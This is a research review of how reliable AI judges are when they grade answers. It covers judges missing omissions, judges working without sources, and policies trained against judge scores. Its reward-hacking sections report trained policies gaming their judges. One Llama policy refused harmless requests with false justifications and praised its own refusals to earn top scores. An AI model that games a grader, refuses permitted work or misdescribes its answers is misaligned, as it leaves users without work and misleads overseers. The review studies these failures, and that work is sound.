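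Thinking helped in a related test where the models wrote the keys themselves. Without it, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 higher in F1 when judging whether a single word belonged than when listing all the words that did. With thinking, the gap shrank to 0.01. The prompt in this test supplied a simple rule, so the model could go through the words one at a time. When the models had to write tests for computer programs, where no such rule existed, thinking narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.27 to 0.10 and did not help GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues tested writing keys, which is a different task from reviewing someone else's.

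More reasoning effort also reduced omissions when GPT-5.4 explained its own decisions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the factors the model cited with those that affected its choices. When the model recommended an advisor, 76% of its explanations left out a factor more important than one they cited without reasoning, compared with 40% at high effort.

Fox and colleagues mention a study on mental-health chatbots that found omissions easier rather than harder, though they attribute this to its different task and measure.

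A model can also notice that a fact is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked a necessary fact, which they should have declined to answer. Reinforcement learning raised the share of questions that a Qwen3 thinking model declined from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the model still answered some that it had recognised as incomplete. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models often identified the missing information early but kept reasoning at length when they should have stopped. These models were answering questions rather than judging notes, but if a judge behaves the same way, it could notice a missing allergy while reasoning and still give the note full marks.

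## Answers judged without the sources behind them

GPT-5.4 missed most omissions when it judged clinical notes, even though it had the transcript of each consultation. Many judges have even less information, because they see a question and an answer but not the documents behind the answer. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues measured how much worse judges do without these documents, and found that using a more capable model did not make up for the missing sources. They did not vary thinking, so its effect on judges without sources must partly be inferred.

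### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same items with and without the source, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. One set of items came from RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers based on supplied passages, with errors marked by people. This set had 250 answers with a total of 384 marked errors, and 50 answers with none. The judges had to quote any text they thought was wrong. The other set was 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have checked against documents. The table gives the range across the three judges.

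| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, F1 for finding the marked errors | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| RAGTruth, share of an error-free answer's text flagged | 73% to 80% | 25% to 57% |
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |

On RAGTruth, Opus without the source had an F1 of only 0.217, compared with 0.336 for Gemini with the source, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token. Capability did matter when the judges had the source, and Opus then scored 0.476. On LLM-AggreFact, the three judges had similar scores both with and without the source.

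This compares models, not thinking time. Kumar and colleagues report the sampling temperature and the number of votes, but no thinking settings. Opus's results without the source might have been better or worse if it had thought for longer.

Without the source, the judges tended to be too suspicious and flagged many correct claims. On LLM-AggreFact, Gemini wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Judging by its balanced accuracy, it also caught more of the unsupported claims when it had the document, about 74% instead of 58%. On summaries of news articles, Gemini flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones without the article, compared with 84% and 31% with it.

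Counting the errors found can therefore overstate how well a judge performs without the source. On a larger RAGTruth sample, when any overlap between Gemini's quotations and the marked text counted as a find, Gemini found 95% of the marked errors without the source and 92% with it. When a small model instead checked whether each complaint identified the actual error, the figures were 65% without the source and 91% with it.

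### An error that fits the rest of the answer

Suppose an answer says that a museum opens at 10, closes at 5 and is therefore open for seven hours, but the source gives the closing time as 4. A judge that has only the answer can't find the mistake by rechecking the subtraction, because the wrong closing time is consistent with the seven-hour total.

Kumar and colleagues express the general point as a condition on what reaches the judge. Let w be the source, a(y, w) the correct verdict on an answer y given that source, and h(w) whatever the judge receives of the source. The judge can always be right only if

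h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y

A judge can always be right only if any two sources it can't tell apart call for the same verdicts. A judge that doesn't see the source can't tell any sources apart. Suppose an answer about the museum gives 5, and the source gives 4 in 30% of the cases where the judge sees this answer and 5 in the rest. The judge does best by always accepting the answer, which makes it wrong in 30% of cases. Thinking can lower that error rate only if the judge learned something about the museum in training.

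Kumar and colleagues tested whether a consistency check would help by giving Gemini a detector for contradictions within the answer. Gemini's false positives fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of marked errors it found also fell, from 65% to 30%. The check could not find errors that contradicted only the source.

Another of their tests, which is closer to thinking, used HaluEval, a dataset that pairs questions with right and invented answers. They had Gemini write out the relevant knowledge before its verdict, without giving it that knowledge. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 83% to 65%, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.645 to 0.612. Gemini may have been checking the answers against its own reconstruction of the facts. This result is a reason to doubt that more text before the verdict would help, although one written step is not the same as a larger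 thinking budget.

Gemini also did better on these items when it did not see the question. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, and it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers instead of 54%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to arrive at its own answer and reject any that differed, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

Reasoning can also raise false alarms by adding checks. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, detected misinformation less accurately than ordinary models of similar size. It ran more checks on each item and tended to call the item fake if it failed any one of them. If each check wrongly finds a fault 5% of the time, independently of the others, ten checks will wrongly flag a sound item about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The paper's comparison is also between different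 models, so it only suggests what longer thinking might do.

### Substitutes for the source

Other material that looks relevant can make a judge worse. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini the source for a different RAGTruth item, its false positives rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On the news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge flagged accurate sentences that the reference summary didn't cover, as if that summary included everything in the article. A reference answer helped on HaluEval's questions, which have a single right answer.

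Mistaken complaints also make answers worse when a model acts on them. In one test, a model revised its answers to HaluEval questions after feedback from a judge that had the question but not the source, and the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. A plain instruction to revise lowered it to 74%, so the feedback was not measurably worse than revising without it. The harm was clearer when the task was to follow detailed instructions that the judge could not see. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after the judge's feedback, while a plain instruction to revise raised it to 87%.

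### Knowing when a question has no answer

A judge that lacks the source could reply that it cannot tell. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning makes a model more willing to do this. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer or answer only with caveats. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but does not give the dog's weight. The researchers made other questions by deleting necessary context from mathematics and science problems.

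Two reasoning models, the version of Llama 3.3 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen 2.5 32B-based s1.1, were compared with the ordinary models from which developers had trained them, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science problems. When a problem lacked context, they often invented it and then solved the problem.

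Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the thinking budget of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more thinking, the model became more accurate on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, it abstained no more often in one set of mathematics problems and less often in another. The distilled R1 model showed the same trend, but raising o1's effort level had mixed effects.

The models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable, but that their answers don't reflect it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards push models towards definite answers. When they compared versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.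 J1's training likewise gives no reward for replying that an answer cannot be checked.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and they were answering questions rather than grading answers. A judge that must choose between two answers cannot abstain. The facts missing from the questions are also easier to notice than a missing source. Anyone who tries to work out the dog's dose will find that they need its weight, but a one-sided report can look complete. A prompt describing when to abstain did raise abstention in both kinds of model, so models may fail to abstain partly because their instructions don't say they can.

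### Reports that leave out contrary evidence

Nobody appears to have directly tested judges on reports that cite every source accurately but leave out contrary sources, let alone with different thinking budgets. Citation checks usually look for other faults. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for legal research reports, checks whether each cited source exists, says what the report claims and applies to the case. A report can pass all three checks and still leave out contrary sources.

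The closest experiment is in *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). A model planted a single flaw in each of a set of reports by AI research agents, and 14 judges scored the original and flawed copies separately. One kind of flaw was evidence omission, in which the report drops evidence that the agent had found. Across 200 pairs with all kinds of flaw, the best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the original higher 47.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 35.0% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so these figures are not comparable with results from paired discrimination, where chance is 50%.

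Judges did better when they scored a report one passage at a time. With a marking guide, this method raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%, and made some flaws, including omitted evidence, easier to detect. The researchers varied whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but not the thinking budget. Asking for reasoning mainly helped stronger judges that also had the marking guide. The omitted evidence did not have to contradict the report's conclusion, so the test does not show whether judges notice one-sided reports.

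Adding accurate citations to a one-sided report might make a judge more confident in it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which leading models grew more confident as they received more context, even though the context was still not enough to answer the question.

### Two favourable trials and three missing ones

Without a direct experiment, a made-up example can show what a judge could infer. In it, a report recommends a drug and cites two favourable trials but does not mention three unfavourable ones. As in the earlier calculation with three studies, the drug is equally likely to work or not, and each trial is favourable with probability 0.7 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. The table shows what a naive judge would conclude if it treated the trials disclosed to it as the only ones.

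| What the judge has | Trials it knows about | Belief that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 2 favourable | 0.84 |
| The report and both cited papers | 2 favourable, now confirmed | 0.84 |
| A search that finds one missing trial | 2 favourable, 1 unfavourable | 0.70 |
| A search that finds two | 2 favourable, 2 unfavourable | 0.50 |
| A search that finds all three | 2 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 0.30 |

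With only the report, a judge can check whether the conclusion follows from two favourable trials. It can also take into account that the report mentions no unfavourable results and does not explain how the author looked for trials. Suppose the judge therefore considers it equally likely that the two trials are the only ones or that the author left out three unfavourable ones. If the probability that the drug works is 0.84 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, the judge's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.57.

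That is a useful correction if the report presents the drug's benefit as settled. But the judge cannot determine whether any trials are missing by thinking longer, unless it learned about them in training.

The cited papers let the judge confirm that the trials exist and had the reported results. It might discover that a benefit appeared only in a small subgroup of patients. But if the judge only checks the report's statements against the papers, it will finish as confident as it started. The papers may also discuss earlier trials, and a judge that reads them for omissions could find the name of a trial the report left out. Thinking could help here, because the judge has to work out that it should look for something the report never mentions.

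A search can settle the matter if it finds the missing trials. A search that finds nothing is also informative if it was likely to find any that existed. If it had a 90% chance of finding at least one missing trial, finding none lowers the probability that trials are missing from 0.50 to 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09. The judge's belief in the drug then rises from 0.57 to about 0.80. If the search had only a 30% chance, the probability falls only to 0.41, and the belief rises only to about 0.62.

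Finding the trials still doesn't show that the author hid them. The author may have missed them, written the report before they appeared, or excluded them for poor methods. A judge can require the report to state where the author searched and why they excluded any trials, and then repeat the search.

### What a search leaves to the judge

A judge can make better use of extra thinking when it can search. In tests by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, more thinking made GPT-5 mini more accurate on questions about hard-to-find documents only when the model had a search tool. The model was answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge looking for trials that an answer left out has a similar task.

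It also has to recognise what matters in the results. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot study using two detective-style stories, reports that models tended to select obviously suspicious details and overlook less noticeable evidence pointing the other way. Long documents are another obstacle. Giving Gemini the full document raised its balanced accuracy on HaluEval's summaries only from 0.689 to 0.700.

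Search results can also be false. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes models, including GPT-5, that were good at recognising misinformation until they received fabricated evidence for it. With the most refined fabrications, their accuracy fell by 44% to 83% in relative terms. A judge that looks for contrary sources can therefore find fabricated evidence that was not in the original report.

A judge may trust an incomplete record too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether cited documents were still in force, using a publisher's record of which documents had replaced others. They did almost perfectly when the record was correct. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than when they had only the documents' texts, and they usually did not mention the gap. Warning the judges that the record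 was unverified or incomplete largely restored the performance of three of the four, but it also brought back their false alarms. An empty search could mislead a judge in the same way, so it is important to tell the judge how much the search covered.

A judge that has found all the evidence must still weigh both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, four judges, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received evidence for and against 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. The prompt explained the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of it, but the judges still ruled for one side on 21% to 48% of the claims. The researcher had turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum, so a judge with a larger thinking budget might do better. Some of the errors may also be defensible, because when two people reviewed 20 claims, there was none that both thought should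 stay unresolved.

GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side in 44 cases where the evidence was two-sided, although it recognised this in 29 of them when asked separately. When it had to list the evidence for and against each claim before its verdict, such rulings fell from 29% to 18%, or by 17 cases. But it also called one-sided evidence conflicting more often, 20% of the time instead of 9%, which added 11 false findings of conflict.

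## Models trained to please a reasoning judge

In nearly all the experiments so far, the judge graded a fixed set of answers. Training a model on a judge's scores is a harder test of the judge, because the model keeps adapting and can find weaknesses that no test set contains. In March 2026, a team from Meta and Yale compared judges with and without reasoning under this kind of training. The scores strongly favoured the reasoning judges, but reading the high-scoring answers cast doubt on that result.

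### One reference judge and its imitators

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge for open-ended answers. They treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct.

They then trained smaller judges to imitate the reference judge, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned only to reproduce its scores. The reasoning judges first learned to copy its written reasoning, then were trained with GRPO, the method used for J1, with a reward for matching its scores.

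Finally, the researchers used the judges' scores as the reward for training three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The model being trained is called the policy. During training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts. If only the training judge's scores rise, the policy is reward hacking, or gaining reward without doing the task better.

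### Near-equal agreement, opposite results

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on fixed answers, and what happened to the policies trained with that judge. The agreement scores are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
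| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's marking guides | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, copied reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, copied reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did. Anyone choosing between them by their agreement on fixed data would have picked the 14B judge, but the reference judge would have scored policies trained with it far lower than policies trained with the 4B judge.

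Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak before it, but no size prevented it. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and none prevented the fall.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose. The reference judge's scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, so the researchers suspected that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. The smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) only reduced the problem. Its policies peaked higher than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart, but then got worse.

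### What the thinking contributed

Liu and colleagues also trained 8B judges on reasoning that the reference judge had written at low, medium and high effort. These judges used an average of 43, 200 and 982 thinking tokens, and their agreement with the reference judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained on the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner and hacked more severely. Training on the medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained on the high-effort judge.

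More thinking was therefore associated with better results in training, but the judges also differed in other ways. Each judge copied different reasoning, and the low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for the other two.

Reasoning did not help judges that had not been trained on the copied reasoning. Judges trained by GRPO alone wrote out their reasoning and agreed with the reference judge nearly as well, but the policies trained against them hacked them much as other policies had hacked the non-reasoning judges. An untrained Qwen3 4B with thinking on was no better as a judge. It soon gave higher scores to the policies trained against it, while the reference judge's scores for them improved little.

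Giving a judge the reference judge's criteria was not enough either. When the 14B non-reasoning judge received a marking guide written by the reference judge for each prompt, it had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained against it still hacked it. The benefit appeared only when a judge had learned to reason the way the reference judge does. J1 is closer to the variant that failed because it learned from verdicts alone, although its labels came from how the answer pairs were made, not from another judge.

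### What earned the high scores

The reference judge gave high scores to answers that didn't help the user. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused a harmless request, such as one for an essay, gave a false justification, and claimed that its refusal was a good response.

The judges' instructions already included a warning about answers crafted to earn a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's prompt several more times to target this particular strategy, without success. In one example from the paper, the reference judge checked for adversarial content in its reasoning, found none, and gave the answer the top score. It relied on the answer's own account of what the task allowed. Like a naive receiver, it missed that the response left out the entire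 requested answer.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The judge was GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, it scored only 39.1%.

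Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama policy on a pairwise reasoning judge, rewarding each answer by its share of wins against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. This policy did even better than the first, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. Without the benchmark's correction for style, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%. Its answers again contained self-praise and misrepresented what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept these claims.

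GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so its mistakes don't show that a reasoning judge from another developer would make the same ones. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also did worse on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the field, says of this result that reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge", meaning the reference judge. The non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that the reference judge did not share, so its scores could reveal when a policy exploited them. Copying the reference judge's reasoning made the small judges more like it, including in their weaknesses. A policy could then succeed by exploiting a weakness that both judges had, and the reference judge's scores could not reveal this.

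The experiment used a single reference judge as the standard, not human ratings. We therefore can't tell how much the policies truly improved before they learned the strategy, or whether a different reference judge would have prevented them from learning it. The policies were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Why fixed tests miss the weakness

Suppose one kind of answer always fools a judge, and only two of the 1,000 answers in a test set are of that kind. The judge can still be right on 99.8% of the set. If training then teaches a policy to write only that kind of answer, the judge will be wrong every time.

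Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which weakness a policy is likely to find first. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics at all. The researchers predicted that the policy would first exploit the flaw with the highest exposure:

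exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

A flaw's exposure is the expected number of answers per step that contain it and pass the judge. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A flaw that passes 95% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of answers has an exposure of about 0.24, so the policy gets far fewer chances to learn it. Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest pass rate in only six.

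A judge's accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was right 97.9% of the time, and the model it was fine-tuned from was right 93.3% of the time. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one. Before training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses were contentless, so a test set of its ordinary output would contain hardly any. That rate was also too low for exploitation to start, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the policy to study them.

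Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group, so a rare success gets a larger advantage. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each accepted answer's advantage is about 0.5. On a problem that the policy can't solve, an answer that fools the judge may be the only success in its group.

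*R-Align* (2026) used two judges with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train copies of the same 8B policy on ordinary training tasks. Rewards from both judges rose steadily. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Fixed tests can still be informative. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. When reward models were used for training, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

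Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, likewise found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end of it (a correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of judge and policy). In the worst case, a policy's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 33% to 2% while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. With the strongest judge, Qwen2.5 7B, the same policy's accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%. These judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and even the strongest accepted a solution whose only mistake was the final sum, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

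### Later tests with trained policies

No study from later in 2026 appears to repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment exactly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) comes closest, and its main result suggests the opposite of their finding. It compares judges fine-tuned to give only an answer with judges trained by GRPO to think first. The thinking judges did better on fixed data, but the answer-only judges generally trained better policies, as measured by a separate learned reference. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which reached a rating of 1,048 with a thinking judge and 1,013 with an answer-only one.

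The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The thinking judges in *Scaling Laws* learned through GRPO, and Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges also failed in training. The later paper suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a thinking judge may learn reasoning that supports the right verdict on its training examples but becomes unreliable once the policy's answers change. Either way, a thinking judge's advantage on fixed data does not guarantee an advantage in training.

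Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used gpt-oss-120b as a training judge and checked it against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The training judge marked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria for each question. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria that the training judge newly credited a policy with meeting but all three checking judges rejected.

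That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. The better judge therefore helped, though the two judges differ in much more than whether they reason.

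The criteria also reversed the judges' preference. With the criteria, the three checking judges preferred the gpt-oss-120b-trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the policy's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

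About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including content. Checking a list of facts one by one was the best way to find omissions in clinical notes. But Mahmoud and colleagues report that using such lists as a training reward correlated with longer answers and more false claims. They did not test whether changing the criteria would prevent this.

### When several judges agree

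A common safeguard is to ask several judges and trust the verdict when they agree. Its value depends on whether they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by checking how strongly judges' errors were correlated, and converted the result into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten small open-weight judges, the correlation was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93% on the same kind of answer pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent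 judges would have.

Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more independent and improved its verdicts a little. A panel of six frontier judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models) was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and its majority vote was right on 90.0% of pairs. Adding five open-weight judges raised these figures to 3.8 independent judges and 91.5% of pairs. That was still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached on their own. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports a panel that did worse than its best member.

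Longer thinking does not seem to make judges' errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges agreed with one another more than with the correct labels. Even at high effort, LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built only to return decisions. This may be partly because judges share false beliefs with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that accepted a wrong answer because they would have given the same one.

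Training against one judge can also produce errors that fool others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3 4B model on its own judgments of its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning.

Judges from other companies had no part in this training, but they were also fooled more often after it. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the training and 92% afterward, and Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%. A panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all accepted it, yet the share of wrong answers it let through still rose from 44% to 55%.

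### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also found that the Qwen judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When it was just told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

This works because a judge that accepts only answers matching its own can be fooled only when it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it works independently of the answer it is judging, it should accept no more than about 7% of the wrong ones. The 72% therefore suggests that the judge told to recompute was still following the policy's solution. Answering first does not help a judge that cannot do the task. On programming problems, the method helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse.

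Open-ended answers are harder to protect this way. Arena-Hard's instructions for its hard prompts also tell the judge to write its own answer first, and GPT-4.1 still preferred Liu and colleagues' second Llama policy 86.2% of the time. A judge can check whether a numerical answer matches its own, but a good essay can differ from the judge's in every sentence, so the judge still has to decide whether a difference is a fault. It has the same problem with a report that cites different studies from the ones it would have chosen.

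In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team expects model judgments to supply a growing part of the reward used to train frontier models. The team proposes using debate to make those judgments more accurate, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. Audits need not rely on the judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which an auditing agent blind to the judge flagged all six hacked training runs.
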